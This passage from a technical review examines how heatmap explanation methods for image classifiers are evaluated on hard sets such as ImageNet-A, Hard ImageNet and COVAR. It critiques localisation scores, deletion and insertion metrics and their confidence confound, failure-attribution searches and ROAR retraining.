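| Network | Whole photograph | Whole photograph, 800 × 600 | With a detector | Cropped by hand |
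|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | – | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.70% | – | 53.95% | 59.63% |

For ResNeXt-101, a sharper picture added less than two points, while the detector added almost 15 more. SE blocks, which rescale a network's feature maps, helped the plain classifier but made no difference inside the detector. Li and colleagues suggest that SE blocks and the detector both reduce the influence of the background, so using one leaves little of that influence for the other to remove.

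The EfficientNet rows are the cleanest comparison. Training a detector around a ResNet or ResNeXt changes most of its weights, so the gain could come from the extra training. The team lacked the resources to do this with EfficientNet-B7. Instead, they used the ResNeXt-101 detector only to propose 20 regions per photograph, ran the unchanged EfficientNet on each region and took the most confident label. Accuracy still rose by almost eight points, and by about nine for the version trained with AdvProp, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data.

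These results are good evidence that backgrounds contribute to errors on ImageNet-A on average, but not that any particular map was right. Cropping would correct the lynx's misclassification if the bridge had caused it, but it might also do so if the cause was clutter elsewhere in the picture.

Li's team could have checked the maps more directly by comparing how often cropping fixed the errors whose maps missed the object (about 66 photographs) and those whose maps covered it (about 28). If the maps identify the cause of an error, cropping should fix a larger share of the first group. The team later cropped nearly all of ImageNet-A but reported only overall accuracies, so the cropping results can't be used to check the maps.

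### Is it the background or the size?

Cropping also enlarges the object, as does a detector's resizing of the regions it proposes. To separate this effect from the loss of background, Li and colleagues tried showing ResNet-50 the crops at close to their original size. For example, an object that measured 107 by 73 pixels in the ordinary input went into the network at 112 by 112. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% when every crop filled the full 224 by 224 pixels. They attribute the rise from zero to 16.94% mainly to the removal of the background, and the further rise to 25.17% to the larger size.

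That split probably overstates the background's effect. The control still enlarged some objects, up to doubling their longer side, because ResNet-50 accepts only certain input sizes. A ResNeXt would also have been a better choice than ResNet-50. ImageNet-A was filtered to keep only images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, so its accuracy starts at zero and almost any new framing is likely to look like an improvement.

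Input size strongly affects accuracy on small objects. In 868 photographs, the object's longer side spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture. With the background removed, accuracy on these photographs was 7.60% at the original size and 27.53% at double the size.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied the two factors separately. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along their bounding boxes and used a program to fill the holes with plausible background. They then pasted each object at three sizes onto either its own background or one from another photograph chosen at random. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy with the object centred in a picture 224 pixels wide.

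| Width of object | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 46.58% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 28.44% |
| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 8.71% |

Swapping the background makes the network lose 29% of its correct answers when the object is large and 77% when it is small. Position matters less. Moving the smallest object to a corner of its own background lowered accuracy from 38.62% to 32.53%. The pasted rectangles have visible edges, which probably hurt accuracy, but the edges alone don't explain why a random background lowers accuracy so much more when the object is small.

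Size and background are therefore not independent causes, and there may be no correct way to divide Li's 25 points between them. When an object is small, the network has less information about it and relies more on the surroundings. A heatmap that marks the background of a tiny fox may correctly show what the network used, but no heatmap of a single photograph could show that the network used the background because the fox was small.

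### Errors that survive the crop

Li's team also built a set in which background should matter less. From the cropped photographs, they removed those whose object had been extremely small for its class and those that ResNet-50 could recognise. For the rest, they trimmed the original photographs until the object filled its class's usual share of the picture (12% for a volleyball, 68% for a red fox). The resulting set, ImageNet-A-Plus, has 3,286 pictures.

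EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on these pictures, up from 35.48% on the untrimmed versions. Li and colleagues then tested people on 600 of them. Two of the four volunteers failed a qualifying test on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7%, and for 92% of the pictures at least one of them was right. Two people are a small sample, and the filter had removed only pictures that were easy for a network. Still, most of the pictures are recognisable to people, and one of the best networks of 2021 misclassified about half of them with the objects at a normal size.

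Some of these errors appear to come from the object itself. ResNet-50 classified a red fox as "flamingo" and a chameleon as "lynx", which the team attributed to unusual shapes, and it classified a monarch butterfly under gauze as "apron". A heatmap that covers the fox could be entirely faithful to the model even though the label is wrong.

### Two localisation scores

Judging maps by eye is slow and subjective, so most studies score them against human-drawn boxes or outlines. Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The tester picks a threshold, marks every pixel whose value in the heatmap exceeds it, and divides the area shared by the marked region $B$ and the human annotation $A$ by the area that the two cover together:

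$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B \cup A|}$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It uses only the heatmap's highest-valued pixel. A map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the annotation, and the final score is the fraction of maps that score a hit.

Suppose the stingray photograph is divided into a grid of 64 squares, the animal's box covers 16 of them, slightly off centre, and we know that the network classified the photograph as "volcano" because of the sea floor around the animal. Four heatmaps would score as follows.

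| Map | Squares marked | Of these, in the box | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map for "volcano" | 20 | 2 | 2/34 = 0.06 | miss |
| Object finder that ignores the network | 20 | 16 | 16/20 = 0.80 | hit |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 16 | 9 | 9/23 = 0.39 | hit |
| Whole picture | 64 | 16 | 16/64 = 0.25 | no single peak |

The only map that explains the error gets the lowest score. Averaging over many photographs does not correct this if the errors mostly have the same cause. Suppose the background caused 70 of 100 errors and the object caused the other 30, and the object covers the centre in 60 of the 100 photographs. In the pointing game, a perfectly faithful method would score a hit on 30 photographs, a method that always points to the centre would score 60, and a method that always points to the object would score 100.

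*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that the pointing game checks for regions that mattered to the annotator, not to the classifier. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) concedes that cases where a heatmap misses the object may be the most insightful, since they suggest that the classifier used something unexpected. It still defends the game as a minimum standard, arguing that if existing methods score highly, classifiers must mostly rely on the objects, so a good new method should score about as well.

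This defence is reasonable for photographs that the classifier gets right, though even there a method could score highly just by finding objects. It fails for errors on ImageNet-A, because Li's cropping experiments give good reason to think that the background often contributes to them. On these errors, a high score for the predicted label's map is as likely to indicate a bad explanation as a good one.

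A tester could instead score the map for the true label. Li and colleagues say that these maps had a good chance of landing on the right region, but they give no figure. Even a perfect score would not explain why the classifier made the error.

### What a blob in the centre can score

Localisation scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Objects in ImageNet sit mostly in the centre, and Fatima and colleagues estimate that the bounding boxes fill about half the picture on average. A map that marks every pixel would therefore get an IoU of about 0.5, and a method that scores 0.5 on such pictures may be no better at locating objects than that map.

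The centred blob is a harder baseline to beat because ImageNet-A and ObjectNet have a centre bias, as the zoom study found. Zhang, Lin and their co-authors already compared their method with a pointer fixed on the middle of the picture. If a method scores 65% and the fixed pointer scores 60%, the method's contribution is five percentage points.

In the original game, testers make a map for every class present in a photograph, so a picture of a zebra and an elephant counts twice. This also protects against procedures that ignore the label, since one that always marks the zebra will get the elephant wrong. Zhang, Lin and their co-authors found that their basic map for "elephant" also lit up the zebra, and they had to subtract a map for "non-elephant" to remove that highlighting. Hard sets of single objects lack this protection. ImageNet-A's makers chose photographs showing only one of their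 200 classes, so a procedure that ignores the label will often mark the right object anyway.

Small changes in the rules can also alter the scores. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) requires the peak to fall within the object. *There and Back Again* (2020) accepts a peak within 15 pixels of the object and averages accuracy across classes. This tolerance widens a 28-pixel target to 58 pixels, which roughly quadruples its area. For the smallest objects in ImageNet-A, the tolerance would affect scores more than most differences between methods.

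In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied systems that learn to locate objects from labels alone. Many of these build on class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Developers had been using human-drawn locations to choose their systems' settings. When Choe's team tested the five most recent methods under a single protocol, none was much better than class activation mapping. An IoU threshold is also such a setting, so a tester who tunes it on human-drawn boxes is partly measuring the effect of that tuning.

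### Photographs where the background gives the answer

ImageNet-A has no object outlines, but other sets do. ImageNet-S has them for 12,419 validation photographs from 919 ImageNet classes. These are mostly ordinary pictures, so they are more useful for checking heatmaps against outlines than for finding classifier errors.

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides object outlines for classes with unusually strong background cues. An earlier study had inspected the five internal features that contributed most to each ImageNet class in a ResNet-50. For 15 classes, including "ski", "snorkel", "hockey puck" and "balance beam", all five responded to something other than the object. Hard ImageNet contains 19,097 training and 750 validation photographs from these classes. On test pictures with known outlines, the human annotators' IoU averaged 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match.

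The team removed the objects and checked whether two networks still gave the original label. They greyed out the object, greyed out the whole box around it, or covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. On Hard ImageNet, a small vision transformer called DeiT still picked the original label out of 1,000 more than half the time under all three treatments, several times the rate for RIVAL10, a comparison set of more typical ImageNet objects. The team also added noise to either the object or the background, and on Hard ImageNet, noise in the background often did more damage than noise in the object.

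Grad-CAM maps overlapped the object outlines less on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10 for every network tested. Some of the lowest-scoring maps highlighted the gymnast instead of the balance beam, the dogs instead of the sled, and the keys instead of the space bar. This agrees with the removal tests, but the overlap scores (intersection over union, or IoU) would be poor evidence alone, because Hard ImageNet's objects are smaller, which limits the score. If a ski covers 5% of a picture and a coarse map marks 20%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.25, even if the map covers the whole ski.

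Hard ImageNet's objects are less centred than RIVAL10's, so a heatmap that only highlights the middle of the image should do worse there. That makes Hard ImageNet a better test of localisation than ImageNet-A. The standard crop sometimes removes the object entirely, and testers should exclude photographs where this happens.

A low overlap score may be most useful for finding images to investigate. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, Moayeri (2022) sorted the RIVAL10 images by the overlap between map and object, and looked for background cues in the images with the least overlap. A removal test can then check whether the network relies on those cues, so nobody has to decide from the score alone whether the map or the network is at fault.

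*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests networks on a collection of real photographs that show a class's background cue without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird, so the test needs neither heatmaps nor image editing. A network that relies on the object should give these photographs a lower probability for the class than it gives real examples. All the networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set did badly. When a network labels such a photograph with the missing object's class, the object can't be the cause, so a heatmap for that label should mark something that is actually in the photograph. A tester can check at least this much without relying on another heatmap.

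### Eight sets, two scores, different winners

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared six heatmap methods on eight annotated image sets, ranging from pets and street scenes to lung scans and X-rays of luggage. ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks were trained on each set. None of the sets is hard in the sense of ImageNet-A, and the scores are averaged over all test pictures without separating right from wrong predictions. For some sets, the annotated explanation is just the outline of the object.

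Methods often do well on one of the two localisation scores and poorly on the other. With ResNet-18 on photographs of men and women, Integrated Gradients had the highest IoU of the six methods (0.34) but the lowest pointing score (0.21). On luggage X-rays, Grad-CAM's IoU was only 0.12, but its peak fell inside the annotated box 70% of the time. A large, loose heatmap region around a small item would produce the X-ray result.

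Grad-CAM's scores on a set of everyday objects are harder to explain. Its average IoU was 0.496 and its pointing score 0.216. The marked region is never larger than the union in the IoU formula, so the share of marked pixels that lie on the object is at least as high as the IoU. A marked pixel chosen at random would therefore hit the object at least 49.6% of the time on average. The brightest pixel hit it less than half as often, which is odd, and Zhang and colleagues do not comment on it. Perhaps they processed the maps differently for the two scores.

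They also write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than the other methods on the two medical sets, but in their own table it has the lowest IoU on both, for both networks. The benchmark is useful for showing how much the choice of score matters. I would not choose a method based on its rankings, and they give no information about heatmaps for misclassified images.

### Sorting CLIP's errors by region

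*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) applies the same idea to CLIP, using a heatmap method that scores regions instead of pixels. CLIP ViT-B/16 divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. The method groups patches with similar numbers into a few regions. It then blocks the network from using each region in turn and measures how much the match between the picture and the label's text drops. A larger drop gives the region a higher score.

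The team sorted the errors by outlining the foreground with a separate program and checking whether the map for the predicted label overlapped more with the foreground or the background. By this measure, only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet were due to the background. Another 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs. The team used the language model GPT-4o to classify which classes were similar, based only on their names.

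The 9.1% and Li's 70% measure different things. Li's team studied an older network on photographs selected because related networks misclassified them. They also counted a map as missing the object if it marked anything else, including another object. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately counted distracting objects as part of the foreground. If CLIP's heatmap marks a bucket instead of the animal beside it, Agarwal's team calls the error foreground-driven, while Li's team would have included it in the 70%.

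Agarwal's team also examined CounterAnimals, a set that divides animal photographs into easy and hard groups to test whether CLIP depends on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group, but the background's share of the errors was nearly the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds therefore does not by itself show that the backgrounds caused the errors.

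The team then built COVAR, which let them change one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a living room. Changes to size, viewpoint, rotation and other factors brought the total to 396,000 pictures. The results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 show why accuracy alone is a poor guide.

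| COVAR pictures | Accuracy | Errors driven by background |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background and smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object reduce accuracy by about the same amount, but only shrinking the object doubles the share of errors attributed to the background. Across the 18 CLIP-style models tested, that share ranged from 28.4% to 50.7% for small objects. Even the model with the best overall accuracy had a share of 30.4%. Fatima and colleagues found the same link between object size and background without using heatmaps.

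Part of the increase may come from the scoring. Suppose a small object covers 3 of the 196 patches and a map marks 20 patches, including those 3. Its IoU is 0.15 with the object and 0.09 with the background. If the map marks 40 patches, still including those 3, its IoU is 0.08 with the object and 0.19 with the background. If errors are classified by the larger IoU, this error changes from foreground-driven to background-driven, although both maps cover the whole object. COVAR also makes objects smaller by generating more scenery around them, so object size and the amount of background change together.

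All these shares are reliable only if the heatmaps are faithful to the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues support the faithfulness of their maps with good deletion and insertion scores, but they did not independently check what caused individual errors. An experiment with a planted background cue could do that.

*Beyond Mean Foils* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that one region can always explain one label. It tests region explanations for two CLIP networks on almost 30,000 photographs containing several kinds of object. A region may support the target label more than it supports the average rival label, or "foil", and still support one particular rival more. Some explanations failed a stricter comparison with the worst foil, the rival that the region supports most. For 92% to 94% of these failures on the larger photograph collection, none of the eight candidate regions passed, so choosing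 another region would rarely have helped. Leaving out rival labels that matched other objects in the picture lowered the failure rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so those objects explain little of the problem. When CLIP is wrong, a neat region on the map may be evidence for several labels at once, and its position alone cannot show why the network preferred the wrong one.

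## Deleting and inserting pixels on low-confidence images

Testers can also score a heatmap without a human-drawn box, by altering the picture and measuring how the classifier's output changes. Deletion removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and tracks the target label's probability. If those pixels contain the evidence for the label, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a blank picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. Both scores work for any target label, including the wrong predictions that localisation scores handle badly.

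However, both scores also depend on the starting probability. This makes it difficult to compare scores on ordinary photographs with scores on hard ones, where classifiers often give the true label very little probability.

### One ranking, two scores

Let $x_{-t}$ be the picture without the top-ranked fraction $t$ of its pixels, and $x_{+t}$ a blank picture with only that fraction added. For a target label $c$, the scores are the areas under the two probability curves:

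$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{+t})\,dt$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a tester removes a quarter of the pixels at a time, and the probability falls through 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 of its starting value. With straight lines between the points, the area is

$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0\right) = 0.325$$

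times the starting probability. Suppose also that the insertion curve rises through 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 of the probability for the full picture, which gives an area of 0.675 times that probability. The scores for a confident and a less confident case are then:

| Probability for the full picture | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

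Although the pixel ranking is equally good in both rows, the less confident case looks three times better under deletion and three times worse under insertion.

The choice of target label has the same effect within a single picture. If both deletion curves had the same shape, the stingray photograph's "volcano" map would score 0.29, with its curve starting at 0.878, and its "stingray" map would score 0.01, with its curve starting at 0.03. A tester who averaged such results might conclude that the method explains true labels far better than predicted ones.

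Dividing each curve by the probability for the full image removes the difference in scale, so both cases in the table would score 0.325 on deletion, but it does not remove the effect of the softmax. Suppose that removing some pixels lowers the target label's raw score by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. A probability of 0.9 falls to 0.55, which is 61% of its starting value, while a probability of 0.3 falls to 0.05, or 18%. The less confident case still seems to have the better map, even though the raw score fell by the same amount in both.

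Division also fails when the starting probability is tiny. If the background misled the classifier, the probability of "stingray" might rise to 0.7 while only the animal is visible and fall to 0.03 once the sea floor appears. An insertion curve through 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.03 has an area of 0.40. Dividing by 0.03 gives 13.5, though a perfect map was supposed to score about 1.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) avoid the softmax by tracking raw scores instead of probabilities. They also point out that removing pixels may barely change the target label's score but raise another label's score enough to change the prediction. One of their measures therefore counts how many top-ranked pixels a tester must remove before the predicted label changes. On a low-confidence image, the top two labels may have similar scores, so removing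 a few pixels could change the prediction even if the map is poor.

Comparing methods on the same picture, network and target label is safer, because every method then starts from the same probability. Averages over many pictures still give more weight to those on which the network is confident. Suppose method A beats method B by 10% of the starting probability on 50 pictures that start at 0.9, and loses by 20% on 50 that start at 0.3. A gains 0.09 on each picture in the first group and loses 0.06 on each in the second, so it wins on average even though B's advantage was twice as large in relative terms. A tester should therefore report results separately for each range of confidence.

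### Twelve networks and two opposite verdicts

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, showed how much confidence matters in practice. They tested twelve convolutional networks. Ten were ordinary and robust versions of five architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet-161, with the robust versions trained on images altered to fool them. The other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and altered images. The team made heatmaps with nine methods, of which three use gradients, two use feature maps (Grad-CAM and its predecessor) and four mask parts of the image.

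The team started with ordinary ImageNet validation photographs and dropped those with several bounding boxes or with a box covering more than half the image. They then drew two sets of 2,000. One was random, and the other contained only photographs that both the ordinary and the robust version of a network labelled correctly. For deletion, they set 448 pixels to grey at each step, so it took 112 steps to cover an image.

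The robust networks scored better than the ordinary ones on deletion with all three groups of methods, but worse on insertion. Better heatmaps should have improved both scores. A simpler explanation is that the robust networks were less confident, which improves deletion scores and worsens insertion scores, as in the worked example. Nourelahi and colleagues say the robust networks were about 1.8 times less confident, though the averages in their table (0.85 and 0.51) give a ratio of about 1.7.

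Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. Across single pictures, pooled over ten networks and all nine methods, the correlation was 0.78. Deletion and insertion scores had a correlation of 0.86. Since a good map should score low on deletion and high on insertion, a map that did better on one usually did worse on the other. For a photograph of a pay phone, the maps for the ordinary and the robust GoogLeNet looked much alike, but the robust network did better on deletion and the ordinary one did better on insertion.

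AlexNet had the best deletion scores of the five designs and the worst localisation scores. It also had the lowest confidence, averaged over its two versions. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using deletion and insertion to compare networks whose confidence differs a lot.

Extending this advice to sets of pictures seems reasonable, but it is an inference. The study compared networks on ordinary photographs, while a tester with a hard set compares photographs on one network. The correlation of 0.78 doesn't show whether the advice extends, because it pools ten networks and so mixes differences between networks with differences between photographs. The arithmetic applies to any picture, so the confound must exist on hard sets too. Its size depends on how far the starting probabilities differ and on the target label. On ImageNet-A, the makers' 15% rule applies only to the true label, so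 the confound should distort deletion scores most for true-label maps.

### Which region would restore the true label?

Failure attribution applies these scores to misclassified images. The tester sets the true label as the target and looks for the part of the image that, shown alone, makes the classifier give the right answer. The parts left out may have caused the error.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, built a search for such regions. Their method cuts the picture into a grid of patches and ranks the patches with an existing heatmap. It gathers patches of similar rank into groups, 25 of them in one version, and then selects groups one at a time. At each step it adds the group that most increases an objective with four terms:

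$$\mathcal{F}(S) = s_{\text{conf}}(S) + s_{\text{eff}}(S) + \cos\big(F(S), f\big) + \Big[1 - \cos\big(F(I \setminus S), f\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the part selected so far from the picture $I$, $F$ gives the network's internal features of whatever is visible, and $f$ represents the target label, for example by the classifier's own weights for it. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The third term is high if the features of the selected part match the target, and the fourth is high if the features of the rest of the picture don't. $s_{\text{conf}}$ rewards parts for which the network's prediction is confident, and $s_{\text{eff}}$ rewards groups that differ from each other.

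The team tested the method on 400 misclassified photographs of birds, two for each of 200 species. They took the first ranking from three existing methods: Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, which are variants of Grad-CAM, and HSIC-Attribution, a masking method developed from RISE. The table shows scores for the true species before and after the search. The last two columns give the highest probability the true species reached as the team revealed each photograph, averaged over the photographs.

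| Starting heatmap | Insertion before | Insertion after | Highest probability before | Highest probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| Score-CAM | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.251 | 0.408 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.145 | 0.177 | 0.249 | 0.451 |

Chen's team reports these insertion gains as 52.8%, 51.2% and 18.4%. The last figure should be 22.5%. They seem to have divided the gain by the new score instead of the old one, which gives 18.4%.

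The percentage gains look large partly because the starting scores are low. With HSIC-Attribution, the search added 0.033 to the insertion score on misclassified birds. On 600 correctly classified birds it added slightly more, 0.042, but this was a gain of only 6.1% because the starting score was 0.684. Researchers should therefore report gains on hard images as differences as well as percentages.

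*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, replaced the method with LIMA, which does not need a starting heatmap as the earlier method did. LIMA divides the picture into 49 patches of similar colour, or into objects found by a separate program called Segment Anything, and searches for the most and least important pieces at the same time. The team tested it on CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind, three networks that match pictures with text. For each network they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and 2,000 that it got wrong. The table gives insertion scores for the true label.

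| Method | CLIP, right | CLIP, wrong | ImageBind, right | ImageBind, wrong | LanguageBind, right | LanguageBind, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.535 | 0.183 | 0.470 | 0.224 | 0.475 | 0.150 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.440 | 0.106 | 0.441 | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.086 |
| ViT-CX | 0.441 | 0.124 | 0.428 | 0.113 | 0.349 | 0.082 |
| EAC | 0.435 | 0.109 | 0.456 | 0.112 | 0.434 | 0.172 |
| LIMA, colour patches | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.746 | 0.468 | 0.606 | 0.348 |

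Every method's score drops on the misclassified photographs, by half or more for the four older methods. The confidence confound would produce such a drop, because the true label starts with a low probability on these photographs. This is closer to a direct test on hard images than the comparison of robust networks. But confidence may not be the only reason for the drop, since the methods may also be worse at explaining these photographs.

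The 2025 paper sensibly leaves out deletion for misclassified photographs because the true label's probability is already very low. A curve that starts at 0.15 and has the shape of the earlier example gets a deletion score of 0.05. The twelve deletion scores that the 2024 paper reports for correctly classified birds lie between 0.061 and 0.107, so a mediocre map would beat all of them if the true label's probability started that low.

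On images that CLIP misclassified, LIMA with objects from Segment Anything raised the true label's probability to an average peak of 0.64 with at most a quarter of the picture visible, compared with 0.27 for RISE. CLIP can often recognise the right object in pictures it gets wrong if someone who knows the answer chooses which parts to show it.

### Is the method graded on its own objective?

Insertion measures how strongly the visible part of a picture supports the target label. The third term of the search objective measures nearly the same thing, using the network's features instead of its final probability. The fourth term is similar to deletion. Unlike RISE and Grad-CAM, both search methods therefore choose their regions using criteria very similar to the scores the two papers use to evaluate them.

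LIMA relies even more on these two terms. It gives them weights of 20 and 5, compared with 0.05 and 0.01 for the others. Removing either one from the objective lowered the insertion score for ImageBind's mistakes from 0.468 to below 0.30.

LIMA also scores higher when it searches more. In a test on ImageBind, a very restricted search scored 0.645 on insertion, the standard search 0.746 and a full search 0.810. The standard search sends CLIP 1,660 altered copies of each picture, compared with 500 for RISE in the same experiments. Some of LIMA's lead may come from using more copies.

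LIMA's advantage is less clear on μFidelity, a score that its search does not aim to improve. The 2025 paper computes this score by masking sets of pixels and measuring how well the drop in the label's score matches the importance that the map gave them. On photographs that CLIP classified correctly, LIMA beat RISE by 39% on insertion but by only 3% on μFidelity. On a ResNet-101, LIMA had by far the best insertion score, but HSIC-Attribution beat it on μFidelity by 0.58 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues reply that μFidelity may misjudge maps because a network's output need not be a simple sum of its pixels' effects. This objection is fair, but it does not explain why LIMA's lead should depend so much on the choice of score.

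The insertion results are still facts about the network. If a quarter of a picture raises the probability of "stingray" to 0.64, it does so however that region was found. But this does not show that the rest of the picture caused the error, or that LIMA describes the network's reasoning better than RISE does. According to Cai, Ardoin and Wunder's group, whose own proposal is discussed below, Wang and Wang showed in 2024 that a deletion score can be optimised directly, which produces an order of pixels that changes the prediction as much as possible but no longer describes the model.

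The highest probability found in a search also tends to rise with the number of regions tried, much as the best of 324 crops did in the zoom study. A useful control would run the same search for a label that is plainly absent, such as "park bench" on the stingray photograph. If the search could also raise that label's probability to 0.6, its success with the true label would mean little.

The 2025 paper claims less than the 2024 one. In 2024 the team called the parts left out the cause of the incorrect prediction, whereas in 2025 they describe the regions as counterfactual evidence and say that they have not formally identified causes. The later paper also drops a mathematical guarantee that this kind of search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The guarantee holds if adding a group never lowers the objective and helps less the more groups are already selected.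 The earlier paper argued that both conditions were met, but its proof assumed that each added group contributes to the explanation. This assumption is least likely to hold for misclassified images, because some groups contain the evidence for the wrong label. In LIMA's own tests on ImageBind, revealing another piece sharply lowered the target's score more often for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

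### Unusual pictures with holes in them

Deletion has another problem, which would remain even if every picture started from the same probability. As with RISE's masks, covering part of a picture can itself change the probability. Pictures in a hard set are already unusual, so deletion adds a second distribution shift, and a deletion score cannot separate their effects.

Covering any part of an image can lower a network's confidence, so a larger drop does not always mean that the explanation map found stronger evidence. Suppose a network gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.5 on a tattoo. Covering the top-ranked tenth of the pixels lowers these to 0.6 and 0.1. Covering the same number of pixels in a place unrelated to the map instead lowers the original probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15. The map then accounts for a drop of 0.25 on the photograph and only 0.05 on the tattoo,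 where most of the drop comes from the holes themselves. As a control, a tester could remove pixels according to the map of a different picture, which keeps the holes similar in size and shape.

The choice of filling also affects the scores. Gevaert and colleagues compared three fillings: the average colour of the image set, random values and a blur of the neighbouring pixels. The average colour barely changes a pixel that was already close to it, random values add sharp detail that no photograph has, and a blur may leave the information in place. On ImageNet, deletion scores with different fillings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. The range for insertion was wider, at 0.54 to 0.89, perhaps because the filling covers most of the picture for much of the test.

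The choice of filling for deleted pixels may matter more on sketches, because blurring white paper leaves it white, whereas the average colour would leave grey blotches. A network can treat even a plain filling as part of the scene. Nourelahi and colleagues give the example of a picture of a matchstick, where black pixels represent darkness. Gevaert's team removes at most 15% of the pixels, which keeps the altered picture closer to a normal one but does not test how the map ranks the rest.

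### Retraining on the altered pictures

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. For each explanation method, the tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every picture in the data set, trains a new network on the altered pictures to get it used to missing pixels, and measures its accuracy. The new network should do badly if the method found the important pixels. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

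The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, while the heatmaps explain the original one. Gevaert's team makes this point and adds that a retrained network can learn to use parts of the picture that the original ignored. It can also learn from the holes, since a bird-shaped hole is good evidence of a bird. The team concludes that ROAR tests which pixels are informative in the data, not which pixels a given network used.

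*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives another reason for ROAR's odd results. Many methods give negative credit to pixels that count against the target label. ROAR removes the most positive pixels first, so the most negative ones remain longest. In one picture of a kite, many of these negative pixels lay on the kite itself. A network retrained on the remaining pixels could still recognise the kite, which made the heatmap look bad.

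The softmax can cause part of an object to receive negative credit for the object's own label. Suppose "kite" and "parachute" are the only two labels and have equal raw scores, so each has a probability of 0.5. If a patch of coloured cloth adds 1 to the score for "kite" and 2 to the score for "parachute", the probability of "kite" falls to 0.27. A correct map of that probability must therefore give the cloth negative credit, even though the cloth raises the score for "kite". This may well be common on hard pictures, where a rival label often has a high score.

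Cai's team proposes keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. A good map should preserve what the network needs, so accuracy should stay high after retraining. To save time, they retrain only the network's last layer, which leaves most of the original network unchanged, and they use only a tenth of the training pictures. They say this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

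With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR ranked three gradient methods below random on three small image sets. Keeping the top-ranked pixels instead put Integrated Gradients first each time. The team had expected this on theoretical grounds and counted the agreement as evidence for their test. This reasoning is a little circular, because the same ranking cannot both confirm that Integrated Gradients is good and validate the test. On a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of network, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random, and the team accepted that result and blamed the method.

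Retraining is also awkward on hard sets. ImageNet-A is small, and its pictures would no longer be hard for a network trained on them. A tester could retrain on altered ImageNet photographs and use altered ImageNet-A photographs only for the test. The retrained network would then have seen similar holes in training, and the test pictures would still be unusual, but it might make different mistakes from the ones the maps explain.

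Keeping only the top-ranked pixels also causes a problem when the original prediction is wrong. If a network labels a stingray "volcano" because of the sea floor, a faithful map would keep the sea floor and discard the stingray. A network retrained to give the true label would do badly on the remaining pixels, so the faithful map would score poorly, as it does on localisation. To avoid this, the tester would have to retrain with the original network's predictions as the labels.

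### Filling the gaps more naturally

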